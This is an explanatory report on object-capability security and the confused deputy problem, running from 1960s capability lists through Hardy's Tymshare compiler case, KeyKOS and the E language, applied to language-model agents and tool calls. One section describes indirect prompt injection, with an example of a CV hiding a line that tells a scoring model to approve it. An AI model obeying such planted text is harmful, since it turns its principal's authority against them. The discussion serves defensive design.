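# Object capabilities and the confused deputy problem in language-model agents

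## Permissions, references and tool calls

In object-capability security, a program can act on something only through a reference to it, called a *capability*, and having that reference is all the permission the program needs. The idea goes back to a 1966 design by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn. The usual argument for it is that it helps prevent the *confused deputy* problem, in which a program uses its own permissions on a resource chosen by someone who lacks those permissions. In the original case, a user named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

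Language-model agents are a new setting for this old problem. An *agent* is a large language model, a program that generates text, running in a loop with software that carries out the actions the model writes down, such as sending an email or refunding a customer. Agents read web pages and messages from strangers while they have access to somebody's mailbox or payment account. Researchers disagree about whether this makes agents confused deputies and how much capabilities would help. The vocabulary they use is much older than these agents, and a good part of it fits in a nine-cell table.

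### The access matrix

In access control, a *subject* is whatever acts (a user or a running program), an *object* is whatever the subject acts on, such as a file, and a *right* is one kind of action, such as reading. In *Protection*, Lampson (1971) arranged the three in a grid called the access matrix, with a row for each subject, a column for each object and the rights in the cells. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) give a small example for a Unix computer. In it, `/etc/passwd` lists the system's accounts, `/etc/motd` holds the message users see when they log in, and the file in the middle is in the directory of a user, markm.

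| | `/etc/passwd` | `/u/markm/foo` | `/etc/motd` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | write | none |
| Bob | read | none | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

Reading down a column gives an *access control list*. The one for `/u/markm/foo` gives Alice and Carol the right to write. The system keeps this list with the file and, when a request comes in, checks whether the requester's identity is on it. Reading along a row gives a list of capabilities. Bob's lets him read `/etc/passwd` and `/etc/motd`, and the system keeps it with Bob. Lampson came to both kinds of list because a real matrix is impractical to store as a grid when most subjects have no rights over most objects, which leaves it nearly empty.

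Miller and colleagues argue that the two lists differ in more than how they record permissions, even though both come from one table. They call the opposite view the Equivalence Myth, and their main objection to it is that the lists' references point in opposite directions. An access control list is stored with the file and refers to users. It gives Alice no way to refer to the file, so the system needs a separate scheme for that, normally a set of file names that all programs share. An entry in Alice's own list already refers to the file, so it can both identify the file and establish her right to it.

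Access control lists and capability systems also differ in how finely they distinguish subjects. Someone has to keep the names on an access control list up to date, which is manageable for people but nearly impossible for programs that start and stop all day. In practice, the subjects are therefore user accounts, and every program that Alice starts is treated as Alice. A capability list stays with its subject, so each running program can have its own. Subjects in a capability system also manage their own entries, whereas anyone who may edit an access control list can usually edit all of it, for every user.

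These last two arguments are about systems as people have built them. Lampson's own scheme allowed single processes as subjects and included rules for changing the cells, which most later accounts of the matrix leave out. The argument about direction is stronger, because it follows from where the list is stored. But storing the rights by row only makes it possible to join the reference and the right, and doesn't guarantee it. A system could keep Bob's rights in a list beside Bob and still let him ask for files by name, searching the list for him each time.

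### Two ways to copy a file

To *designate* an object is to pick it out, whether by a name or in some other way. *Permission* is a direct right to use it. Miller and Shapiro (2003), in *Paradigm Regained*, show the difference with two Unix commands:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

Both commands copy the contents of `foo.txt` into `bar.txt`. With the first, the shell (the program that reads typed commands) starts the copying program `cp` and gives it the two file names as strings, which carry no permission. `cp` then asks the operating system to open one file for reading and the other for writing, and the system checks each request against the rights of the user running `cp`. Because the user might type any two names, `cp` has to run with access to every file the user can reach, although this job needs only two.

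With the second command, the shell opens both files before `cat` starts. `cat` receives two file descriptors but not the file names. File descriptors are small integers that index a table of open files, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps a separate table for each process. When `cat` writes to descriptor 1, the number identifies the file and its table entry provides the right to write, so the kernel doesn't need to check which user made the request.

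The number isn't secret, and any program can produce a 1, but a program can't make the number refer to something new. The University of Texas lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* explain that a process gains no access by guessing a descriptor. It inherits descriptors from the process that started it, or another process deliberately passes them on. The entry also fixes what the holder may do, so a process with a descriptor for reading cannot use it to write.

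On Unix, as Miller and Shapiro concede, `cat` still runs with all of the user's rights, even though it doesn't need them here. An object-capability system removes the first style, so a program can reach only what its references lead to.

The rights that `cp` depends on are *ambient authority*. They apply because of who is running the program, and the request does not state which right it uses. Miller and colleagues define the term as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". This may do no harm when a program works for one party, but a program that works for two, as the compiler did, cannot specify whose right to use when it requests a file by name. Norm Hardy, who published the compiler case, summarized the remedy as "don't separate designation from authority". A 2017 post on the blog Habitat Chronicles quotes this maxim fondly but adds that it mainly helps people who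 already understand it.

*Authority* on its own is a wider word than permission. In the matrix above Alice has no right to read `/etc/motd`. Bob has one, and if he sends her the text whenever she asks, she still has no permission to read the file, but in Miller and Shapiro's terms she has the authority, because she can bring the reading about through him. How much authority she has depends on what Bob is willing to do, and the matrix has no column for that. (Hardy's maxim and *Capability Myths Demolished* use "authority" more loosely, for something close to permission.)

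### What happens in a tool call

A language model produces text, and text by itself sends no email. To let the model act, developers give it *tools*: functions in ordinary software, which the model can request by writing in an agreed format. Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling* describe nearly the same cycle. For an assistant that handles someone's email, it runs like this:

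1. The developer writes a description of each tool, with its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. OpenAI inserts these descriptions into the system message, the developer's standing instructions to the model.
2. The model reads those instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and whatever earlier calls have returned. All of it arrives as one stream of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
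3. The model writes a *tool call*. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out, this consists of an identifier, the name of the tool and an object with the arguments. To answer Bob, the model would write `send_email`, Bob's address and the body of the message.
4. A *dispatcher*, which is ordinary code in the application, looks up the function with that name and runs it on those arguments. OpenAI's sample dispatcher takes only a few lines. It has one branch for a weather function, one that passes `to` and `body` to a mail function, and an error for any other name.
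5. The application adds the result to the conversation as more text and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool.

Anthropic runs the code for some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and several searches may run before the developer's application receives any results. For these tools, Anthropic operates the dispatcher instead of the developer, but the model's role is the same.

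The mail function needs a password or an access token, which the application supplies. Developers have good reason to keep such credentials away from the model and any code it writes. An engineering post from Anthropic describes storing tokens in a vault outside the sandbox, the closed-off environment where the model's code runs. A proxy (a go-between program) fetches the right token and makes the outside call. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, uses a similar proxy that writes the real key into each outgoing request. The agent sees only a placeholder unless the developer has turned masking off.

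This protects the key from theft but does much less to prevent misuse, since the model can have an email sent without seeing the password, just by writing the tool's name and an address. The model chooses the address, which is a string, and the permission comes from the application, the same arrangement as with `cp`. Checking the format of the arguments doesn't change this. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, gives the example of an attacker's account number in a request to change where payments go. The number is well formed, so a check on the argument's type will let it through.

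Developers can also take the choice of object away from the model. OpenAI advises them not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. If the customer has already selected an order, the refund tool should have no order number parameter, and the code should supply the number. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work and doesn't mention security, but the result is closer to `cat`. The model can still trigger a refund, but it can't choose a different order to refund.

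*Prompt injection* is text that someone plants in a model's input to make the model do what they want. In indirect prompt injection, that person has no access to the system and leaves the text in an email, web page or document that the model will later process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiting system that uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

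The trick works because of the single stream in step 2. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, which lets developers stop a value from running as a command. A language model has no equivalent. It predicts the next token from all the earlier text, including both the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's hidden line. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over anything that looks like an instruction inside data, and David C expects such measures to make attacks harder, but the underlying mechanism still doesn't separate the two. The candidate has no permission in the recruiter's system, but he has authority there to the extent that his text can get the model to use its tools.

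### Four meanings of "capability"

Writing on agents and access control uses this word in four ways, sometimes more than one in the same paper.

In most writing about AI, a capability is something a model can do, such as write working code or plan a network attack. Mellafe Zuvic uses the word in this sense when he mentions a "capability-adjusted" estimate of how often models attempt unauthorized calls.

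A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call it an "unforgeable ticket", a popular image that Miller and colleagues think has misled people. Someone with a ring of keys, for example, chooses a key and a door separately, and can name a door without being able to open it, whereas choosing an object reference selects both the object and the permission to use it. Miller and Shapiro define a capability more exactly, as a reference that inseparably combines the designation of an object, the permission to access it and the means of doing so.

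CaMeL, a 2025 defence against prompt injection, attaches a record called a capability to every value an agent handles. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the record lists the value's sources and permitted readers, and the system checks it before running a tool. *Data tag* is a clearer name, because the record describes a piece of data and having it does not let a program open or change anything.

Mellafe Zuvic's title uses "capability" in yet another sense. In his paper, "capability gating" means deciding which tools an agent sees at all, as opposed to checking each call and its arguments. This report will call that *tool exposure*. An agent without a refund tool cannot issue refunds, but an agent with one may still specify any payment.

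In Linux, "capability" can also mean a POSIX capability, one of a fixed set of coarse flags. One such flag lets a process change the owner of any file on the machine. Because it designates no particular file, it doesn't meet the security definition. From here on, "capability" means only the unforgeable reference.

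## 1966 to 1975: capability lists and the first principles of protection

By the mid-1960s, some computers ran programs for many people at once. American Airlines' ticketing agents all worked from one central data file, and researchers at MIT shared a machine through separate consoles. Their users wanted to share some programs and data, but a fault in one person's program could not be allowed to damage another's work.

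In *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, Dennis and Van Horn (1965) proposed a set of operations that a shared machine should offer to the programs running on it. The paper is usually dated 1966 because it appeared in a journal in March of that year, but it was first published as an MIT report in December 1965. It covers parallel processing and the naming of files as well as protection, and describes a design rather than a finished system.

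### The capability list

In this design, every running program works inside a *sphere of protection*, the set of things it may use. A list of capabilities, or C-list, defines the sphere. Each entry points to one object and specifies what the program may do with it. The object is often a *segment*, a block of memory that can also serve as a file, but it may be a directory or an input or output device. The *supervisor*, the system's core software, keeps the list.

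To use a capability, a program gives its position in the list. Suppose a program that adds up a month's sales has these three entries:

| Index | Object | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the program's own code | execute and read |
| 2 | sales records | read |
| 3 | totals | read and write |

To store a figure in word 40 of the totals, the program refers to `[3, 40]`. Entry 3 permits writing, so the instruction goes ahead. Writing to `[2, 40]` fails because entry 2 permits only reading, and referring to `[4, 0]` fails because there is no entry 4. Dennis and Van Horn call both failures sphere violations. Either one suspends the program and alerts whichever program set up its sphere.

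As with Unix file descriptors, the program can write any number without gaining a new right, because it cannot edit the entries in its list. It has to ask the supervisor to add an entry, and the supervisor follows fixed rules about what it may add. The number 2 always refers to entry 2 in the program's own list, even if entry 2 in another list is the payroll.

Each list belongs to a *computation*, which is one or more processes working together, so one person can run several programs with different rights. But when a person starts a computation, the supervisor always gives it an owner's capability for that person's root directory, the top of the tree that holds all their files. The program can then look up names and obtain capabilities for everything the person owns, which gives it about as much power as `cp` has on Unix. A program has less power only if another program starts it with fewer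 capabilities.

### Starting a program with fewer rights

Dennis and Van Horn were thinking mainly of debugging, since a programmer testing faulty code doesn't want it to delete his files. In their design, the testing program creates an *inferior sphere* and runs the faulty code there. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, a history of the first such systems, the new sphere starts with an empty list. The testing program then copies in chosen entries with an operation called `grant`, which can also weaken them. Passing on a weakened reference is called *attenuation*.

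Suppose the sales program uses an inferior sphere to run the part of its code that checks the totals for mistakes. It grants this child sphere the code segment and read-only access to the totals. Entry 2 in the child's list might now be the totals, and no entry refers to the sales records. The parent can't grant rights it doesn't have, so it couldn't give the child the right to change those records. It can stop the child, inspect the child's list and remove entries.

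However, an operation called `link` takes a user's name and gives any computation a capability for that user's root directory. The capability gives access only to items that the owner has marked as free to all, so private files stay private. But the computation obtains it without anyone handing it over, which the object-capability model rules out.

### Calling someone else's program

An inferior sphere protects the parent from the program it starts. A shared service also needs protection from its callers. A routine that updates a database for many users must be able to write to the database, but its callers must not. They also have to start the routine at a proper starting point, because jumping into the middle could garble the data.

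For this, Dennis and Van Horn designed the *protected procedure*. The routine's owner creates an *entry capability*, which allows calls to particular starting points and includes a pointer to the owner's list. A caller then uses the `enter` operation, giving the index of the entry capability, a starting point, and the index of one capability to pass as an argument. The call runs as follows:

1. The supervisor suspends the caller and creates a new process that uses the owner's list.
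2. It adds a capability for the suspended caller, which lets the routine return an answer and restart the caller.
3. It adds a copy of the capability that the caller passed.
4. It gives the new process the index numbers of both additions and starts it at the chosen point.

In step 3, the supervisor copies the capability, so the routine receives the caller's object together with the caller's right to use it. If the caller passed only the number 3, the routine would look up entry 3 in the owner's list and act on something belonging to the owner, which would be a small case of the confused deputy. *Early Capability Architectures* notes that, apart from this argument, neither side has access to the other's objects. The argument may be a directory, so a caller can pass many objects at once.

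A group at MIT built the first capability system on a PDP-1, a minicomputer with 12K words of memory and five typewriters. The system used capabilities only for larger resources such as terminals and tapes, and students worked on it until the mid-1970s.

### What a borrowed program can leak

A program may also misuse data it is allowed to have. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who runs a service someone else wrote. Even if the service can read only what the customer gives it, it may pass that input to its owner. Wrong results give the customer evidence for a complaint, but a leak generally leaves no sign. The *confinement problem* is how to run an arbitrary program so that it can't transmit information to any program except its caller.

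Lampson lists some obvious ways for the service to leak data to its owner. It might store the data until the owner next calls it, write to a file in the owner's directory, or send the owner a message. Other leaks use things not normally thought of as messages. The owner has to receive a copy of the bill, so the service can encode a few bits in the amount. If the system prevents one program from writing to a file while another is reading it, the service can open and close a file while the owner repeatedly tests whether it is free, and each test conveys one bit. The service can also vary its load on the machine while another program measures the slowdown. Lampson calls this a *covert channel*, meaning one not intended for communication at all. It may be very slow, but with suitable coding it can carry a message however small the effect on the machine.

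A program with no memory between calls would be safely confined if it never called any other program. Lampson thinks this is impractical, because even ordinary requests to the supervisor count as calls and some of them leak information. He allows calls to trusted programs and requires the system to confine any untrusted program that the service calls. The customer determines what the service can put into the bill and the covert channels. For example, the customer would work out the bill from published specifications, and the service could decline the job. To hide variations in load, the supervisor might slow the program down or add unnecessary disk traffic. Where this would waste too many resources, Lampson suggests limiting the rate of leakage and accepting the rest. He also doubts that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

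How much capability lists help with the direct leaks depends on how the customer runs the service. In an inferior sphere, the customer chooses the service's list and can leave out the owner's directory, but a protected procedure runs with its owner's list and can put the customer's data wherever the owner can collect it. Even an inferior sphere can leak in the 1966 design, because the service could use `link` to find an entry capability that its owner had published, then pass the data through it. A stricter system could remove `link`, but the service could still leak data through its bill and the load it puts on the machine.

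Another approach is to label the data. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* describes ADEPT, a 1967 system that recorded the secrecy level of everything a program read and gave the program's output files the highest of those levels. CaMeL's data tags use a similar idea. Saltzer and Schroeder still considered complete confinement on a shared system "very difficult, or perhaps impossible", because of covert channels.

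### Three design principles

In 1975, nobody had a complete method for building a large system without security flaws. Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight principles for making flaws fewer and less serious, and they saw these more as warnings to designers than as absolute rules. Three of the principles are most directly relevant to agents.

*Least privilege* means that every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to investigate when a privilege is misused.

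Under *fail-safe defaults*, a program has no access unless something specifically permits it. The argument for this is that people notice the resulting mistakes sooner. If a designer forgets to permit something legitimate, a user soon complains. If the system instead permits everything except what is on a list of prohibitions, and the designer forgets one, everything appears to work and the security hole may stay open for years.

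*Complete mediation* requires the system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder add that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Identifying the source is awkward for an agent, because a dispatcher can detect that the model wrote a tool call but not whether the user's request or a stranger's email led the model to write it.

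An inferior sphere fits the first two principles well, since it begins with nothing and receives only what its parent grants. It fits complete mediation less well. The system consults the list at every use, but the entry records a decision that someone made when they handed the capability over, perhaps much earlier.

### The case for and against capabilities

Saltzer and Schroeder credit capability systems with efficiency, simplicity and flexibility. The system can test a request quickly because it needs no further check once a program presents a valid capability, whereas it must search an access control list for the user's name. Capabilities behave much like the address variables programmers already use, and users can arrange them in whatever data structures they choose. Saltzer and Schroeder find them especially useful for passing a procedure exactly the arguments it needs.

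Their objections concern what happens after someone hands over a capability. In their example, Doe lets Smith read a segment and then realizes that it contains confidential information. Doe can't disable Smith's copy of the capability because he doesn't know where Smith stored it. He can destroy the segment, but other people he still trusts may be using it. This is the problem of *revocation*. Smith may also have made copies for others without telling Doe. To find out who can now reach the segment, Doe would have to search every segment in the system for copies and then trace every path to them. Saltzer and Schroeder call this the problem of *review of access*.

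The 1966 design has these weaknesses too. A parent can take a capability back from an inferior sphere, but when one user lends another a capability, the borrower can store it in his own directory. The lender can then end the loan only by deleting the object.

Systems of the period restricted capabilities in several ways. A *copy bit* in a capability could prevent its holder from storing it. Some systems allowed capabilities only in special segments, which made them easier to find, and others limited how many times a capability could be passed along. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that such limits reduce the flexibility that makes capabilities useful for passing arguments.

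Redell, in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, worked on the conflict between handing out access freely and withdrawing it later. As Saltzer and Schroeder report it, he proposed putting an intermediate object between the capability and its target. Doe gives Smith a capability that leads to the segment through this object, and destroys the object to end Smith's access. If Doe uses a separate object for each person, he can cut off one without affecting the others. This answers the objection about revocation, provided that Doe sets up the object beforehand. It helps only slightly with reviewing who has access, because Smith can still share his capability while it works. To support review, Gligor, in *Review and Revocation of Access Privileges Distributed Through Capabilities*, proposed that the system keep a graph of each capability's copies that the programs making them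 cannot access.

Access control lists make both tasks easier. Doe can remove Smith's name from the segment's list and read the list to see who has access. Saltzer and Schroeder say that this only "apparently" settles who has access, since someone else may have the right to change the list. Even a list that nobody can change records only permission, not authority. Miller and Shapiro later disputed the claim that capability systems can't enforce revocation or confinement, arguing that earlier analyses had considered only how a system arranges its permissions. Revocable references in the E language put their answer into practice.

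Saltzer and Schroeder advised combining capabilities with access control lists. Capabilities would handle fast checking in the lowest layer of the system, where designers could control how long they lasted, and access control lists in a layer above would record who was allowed to do what. In their version of access control lists, a program can use any number as a pointer to a segment, and the processor separately supplies the identity of the user for whom the program is running. If that user is on the segment's list, the access succeeds, no matter who chose the pointer.

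## 1977 to 1988: the compiler that overwrote the billing file

Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, lost its billing records because its operating system checked a program's rights but not who had chosen the file. Norm Hardy, who worked there, published the story in October 1988 in a three-page paper, *The Confused Deputy*. He placed the events about eleven years earlier and called his account "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed, so it is safer to read it as a worked example than as an exact record. Hardy had already heard of capabilities and found them neat and tidy, but this incident convinced him that they were necessary.

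### How the compiler lost the records

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX, and customers started it by typing `RUN (SYSX)FORT`. They could also name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare had modified the compiler to count how often people used each feature of the programming language. The compiler wrote these counts to a file called `(SYSX)STAT`, a name the programmers had built into it.

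To write to files in its home directory, SYSX, the compiler needed a right that did not come from its users. Tymshare gave it one by marking the compiler's file with a *home files license*, which let any program that had it write to files in its own home directory.

The billing records were in SYSX too, in `(SYSX)BILL`. The rest took four steps:

1. A user who had come across the name `(SYSX)BILL` gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
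2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open that file for writing.
3. The operating system saw that the compiler had a home files license and allowed the request.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records.

Hardy does not say whether the user meant any harm. Every program involved did what its programmers wrote it to do, and a typing mistake would have had the same result.

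### Checking the file name

A programmer's first thought might be to have the compiler inspect the name before using it. Hardy considers three such checks.

The compiler could refuse any file outside the user's own directory, but that would also stop everyone who has a good reason to send output to another directory.

The compiler could refuse only files in SYSX. The people who wrote the output code could not have included this check, because the name SYSX did not exist yet. The check would also block anyone with legitimate access to SYSX who wanted debugging output there.

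The compiler could instead refuse only `(SYSX)BILL`. But SYSX contained other sensitive files, so the compiler would need a list of them, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

Hardy thinks the output code was correct when written and became wrong when Tymshare added the license. Someone would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file to notice this, and even then it would not have been clear what to change.

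The operating system's rules were getting worse in the same way. For this case alone, the rule for opening a file to write comes to something like this:

```
the user may write to the file
OR (the program has a home files license
    AND the file is in the program's home directory)
```

That takes two boolean operators, "and" and "or". Tymshare's full rule needed fourteen when Hardy last wrote it out. Each clause that allowed a new kind of access opened holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke programs that had been working.

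### Authority from two sources

Hardy traces the failure to the operating system's willingness to open a file if either the user's rights or the compiler's license allowed it. By typing `RUN`, the user lent the compiler all of his rights, and the license added the right to write in SYSX. The compiler's programmers meant it to use the license when saving statistics and the user's rights when writing debugging output. But a request to open a file contained only a name, so the compiler could not specify which right to use.

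Changing the "or" to an "and" would not help, because the compiler could then no longer write debugging output to the user's own directory, where the license does not apply, or save statistics in a file that the user has no right to change.

Tymshare tried a better fix, a new system call (a request that a program makes to the operating system) that let the compiler choose one of its two authorities before opening a file. If it chose the user's authority when it opened the debugging file, a request for `(SYSX)BILL` would fail. This worked for the compiler, but some of Tymshare's other applications soon needed more than two authorities, and programs also had kinds of authority that had nothing to do with files. Hardy reports that there was no obvious way to generalize the call and that the changes spread through the system. The fix also depended on programmers remembering to choose the right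 authority.

Hardy leaves it as an exercise to show that access control lists don't solve the problem. Suppose Tymshare abolishes the license and gives each file in SYSX its own list, with the compiler on the list for `(SYSX)STAT` but not on the one for `(SYSX)BILL`. The billing records are now safe from the compiler. But a user can still name `(SYSX)STAT` as the debugging file, and the operating system will let the compiler overwrite the statistics because the compiler is on that file's list. Hardy warns anyone attempting a solution without capabilities that this file needs protection too. A narrower permission puts fewer files at risk, but the compiler must still be able to write to at least one file that its users must not overwrite.

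People still often take the problem for a bug in the deputy. In *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, Miller (2026) posted an AI system's explanation of the term to a mailing list for capability researchers. Its suggested remedies included cleaning up the input and giving the program fewer privileges. Alan Karp, another member of the list, replied that neither has anything to do with confused deputies. He also objected to having the deputy check the requester's permissions, because in many settings knowing them would violate a policy or even a law, such as US medical privacy rules. His point about privileges goes a little too far, since the separate lists above did save the billing records, but he is right about the cause.

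### One capability for each file

In Hardy's solution, the compiler starts with a capability for the statistics file, and the user supplies another for the debugging output. The compiler uses the first to save statistics and the second to write debugging output, so when it chooses a file, it also chooses which authority to use. It doesn't need file names, and the system has no separate rule to apply about who may open which files.

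| What the user wants as the debugging file | When the user gives a name | When the user gives a capability |
|---|---|---|
| a file of his own | works | works |
| a file in SYSX that he may write to | works, unless the compiler refuses SYSX | works |
| `(SYSX)BILL` | overwrites the billing records | he has no capability to give |
| `(SYSX)STAT` | overwrites the statistics | he has no capability to give |

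When the compiler accepted file names, anyone could tell it to overwrite the billing records by typing `(SYSX)BILL`. If it accepts only capabilities, users can specify only files they hold capabilities for, and the user has none for the billing file. The compiler therefore never receives a request it must refuse, and its programmers don't need to know that the billing file exists. The second row also shows why this is better than a check for SYSX, since someone with legitimate access to a file there can still use it by passing its capability.

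The University of Texas slides *The Confused Deputy* suggest that, on Unix, a small launcher program could open the debugging file and pass the compiler a descriptor, much as the shell does for `cat`.

Hardy argues informally that, with capabilities, an outsider can no longer direct the compiler's authority at a file of his choosing. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally defined what it means for a program to be free from such attacks, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. Capabilities do not make the compiler's own code correct, so a programmer could still mix up the two capabilities and send debugging output to the statistics file. They also don't protect the billing records from a clerk who has a capability for them and passes it by mistake.

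His paper also leaves out some of the compiler's work. On the mailing list, Karp asked how the compiler gets permission to read the source code and write the finished program. Another member, William Leslie, assumed that on Tymshare's system it used the rights of whoever ran it, as on Unix. Matt Rice pointed out that the capability version is harder to describe, because source files commonly refer to other source files by name, and a capability for the main file is not enough when that file refers to others. Rice suggested that the caller could pass a table pairing each name with the contents of a file, so that the compiler could look up names only in that table.

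### KeyKOS

The subtitle of Hardy's paper, "or why capabilities might have been invented", describes a hypothetical origin, since Dennis and Van Horn had published their design more than a decade before the incident and Tymshare was already building its own capability system. Work on that system, first called Gnosis, began in 1975, according to *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* by Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues. Tymshare wanted more accurate accounting than any system then offered, service around the clock, and enough security for customers who did not trust one another to share a machine. Ann Hardy, a Tymshare vice president, said in an interview for the Computer History Museum (2016) that she took the system to a new company, Key Logic, after McDonnell-Douglas bought Tymshare in 1984. It had been running commercial applications since January 1983, and at Key Logic it became KeyKOS.

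KeyKOS calls capabilities keys. Each running program belongs to a *domain*, which combines the program's memory with the keys it may use. Hardy (1985) writes in *KeyKOS Architecture* that objects have "no intrinsic authority", so a domain can do only what its keys allow. Even a domain created by a directory's owner cannot open that directory without a key to it. The system stores keys apart from ordinary data. A program refers to a key by its slot number, as it would to an entry in a C-list, and the kernel never handles a file name.

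Users still type names, however, and KeyKOS has directories to look them up in. The important difference is where the lookup takes place. In KeyKOS, Hardy's compiler would run roughly as follows:

1. The user types a command with the name of a debugging file. His command program, which has a key to his directory, looks the name up there and finds the file's key. If he types `(SYSX)BILL`, it finds nothing to send.
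2. The command program calls the compiler and includes the keys for the source code and the debugging file in its message. A message can contain up to four keys.
3. The call reaches a domain that creates a fresh domain for this one compilation. The new domain has the keys from the message and a key to the statistics file, which Tymshare installed. It does not inherit the user's other rights.
4. The compiler does its work, replies through a key that the kernel created for the purpose, and destroys its domain.

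Step 3 also deals with the *Trojan horse*, a program that does its advertised job while secretly misusing the rights of the person who runs it. Hardy calls this the companion problem. On Tymshare's older system, a dishonest compiler could have read or deleted any of the user's files, but in KeyKOS it could reach only files whose keys it had received.

The compiler could still give away the source code, which is Lampson's confinement problem. KeyKOS deals with this through *factories*, objects that build domains of a particular kind. Before handing over any data, a customer can have his own factory inspect the supplier's factory for keys that lead outside. *Security in KeyKOS*, by Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, calls such a key a *hole* if a program could send information through it. Hardy's compiler has a hole, because it could copy the customer's source code into the statistics file for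 Tymshare to read. Leslie made the same observation on the mailing list, and Rice replied that the system might narrow the hole to a single number of fixed size. The key that prevents confusion when the compiler writes its statistics also lets it leak the source code, so the customer has to decide whether to accept that key.

KeyKOS also made attenuation stricter. In earlier capability systems, a program with read-only access to a folder could fetch a key stored inside it and use that key to change something further down. The KeyKOS *sense key* weakens every key that a program fetches through it, so the program can browse the whole structure without changing any of it.

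The design also includes Redell's method of revocation, in which the owner destroys an intermediate object. But Rajunas and colleagues warn that if two programs can exchange keys, destroying that object may not cut the connection, because the programs may already have set up another. The researchers proposed a database of every connection in the system for reviewing who has access, but in 1986 they had only a prototype.

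### Adding capabilities to an older system

Hardy had feared that capabilities would fill most of the system's storage. He reports that Key Logic's systems performed excellently and were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access control lists, because capabilities replaced so many special-purpose mechanisms. His paper gives no measurements, and he was senior architect at the company that sold KeyKOS. Rajunas and colleagues report that a call from one domain to another took about 200 machine instructions on an IBM 370, including the change of program, memory and access rights.

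He was less hopeful about mixed systems. He thought designers who had added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. He concluded that capabilities "must be the foundation of the system". This conflicts with the advice of Saltzer and Schroeder, who had recommended access control lists in a layer above capabilities.

Hardy doesn't name the systems he had in mind, but Rajunas and colleagues criticize one popular combination, in which every capability carries a security label that the kernel checks at each use. The checks slow the system down. They also put the decision in the wrong place, because the kernel handles pages of memory and has no information about which pages make up a payroll or a medical record. Rajunas and colleagues preferred to let programs copy and pass capabilities freely, and to control which groups of programs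 could communicate.

KeyKOS could run older operating systems, including Unix, as programs on top of its own kernel, and they behaved as they did on ordinary machines. Programs inside such a Unix would still ask for files by name and rely on their users' rights, so a compiler there could overwrite a billing file as Tymshare's had. The damage would be confined to that Unix, because it would have only the keys it had been given.

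## 1997 to 2006: the E language and the object-capability model

In KeyKOS, the kernel stored every key in a protected slot. The programming language E gets similar protection from ordinary references between objects. An *object* here is a piece of running code together with the references it holds, and it acts by sending messages to other objects.

The company Electric Communities made the first version of E, now known as Original-E, by extending a restricted form of Java. It used the language for a shared virtual world that ran across machines whose owners did not trust one another. The company wanted to let users add their own code to this world, but delayed the feature until it could be offered safely, and failed before then. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), describes the open-source language that grew out of this work and its security model. Miller doesn't present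 the model as new. James Morris had treated a programming language as a capability system in 1973, and Miller's rules for obtaining references closely follow the "locality laws" that Carl Hewitt and Henry Baker published in 1978.

### Four ways to obtain a reference

In E, an object's variables serve as its C-list. The name `carol` in an object's code selects one of the references that object holds, and the same name in another object may select a different reference. To use Carol, the object sends a message along the reference, and the system makes no further check, so a diagram of which objects hold references to which also shows which objects are permitted to use which.

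This is secure only if objects can't pick up references in other ways. Miller allows four ways for an object called Bob to obtain a reference to an object called Carol:

- **Initial conditions:** Bob already has the reference when the analysis starts.
- **Parenthood:** Bob creates Carol, and at that moment has the only reference to the new object.
- **Endowment:** Alice, an object that already refers to Carol, creates Bob with that reference built in.
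- **Introduction:** Alice refers to both Bob and Carol, and sends Bob a message containing the reference to Carol.

In an introduction, Alice holds references to Bob and Carol, and her code contains the line `bob.foo(carol)`. The call sends Bob a copy of her reference to Carol, and Alice keeps both of her own references. Bob never receives the name "carol" and can store the reference under any name. As with `cat`, the caller looks up the name and passes on what it found.

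Alice needs both arrows for this. Even if she created Carol, she can't share the reference with Bob unless she can reach Bob. Lampson's account of capabilities left this condition out, and according to Miller, an early system called Cal-TSS did not enforce it. Without the condition, a service could pass a customer's secrets to its owner even if the customer had given it no connection to the owner. Miller describes the condition's effect as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references joins two groups of objects, neither group can create one.

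### What the language must leave out

Many languages have objects and references. To turn those references into capabilities, a language designer has to remove every other way for objects to affect one another.

In an object-capability language, programs must be unable to forge pointers. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) gives the counterexample of C++, which lets a program convert any integer into a pointer and so reach any address in memory. Objects must also be unable to look inside each other, since an object's private variables contain its references.

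Global variables that programs can change are another problem, because two objects that nobody has introduced can use them to exchange references. Java permits such variables. It also lets any code import certain system classes by name, some of which give access to the outside world. Miller calls such a name a *magic name*, because it gives the code a power that whoever loaded the code did not supply and cannot withhold. Two Java classes that both import `java.lang.System` can communicate by changing the variables for standard input and output.

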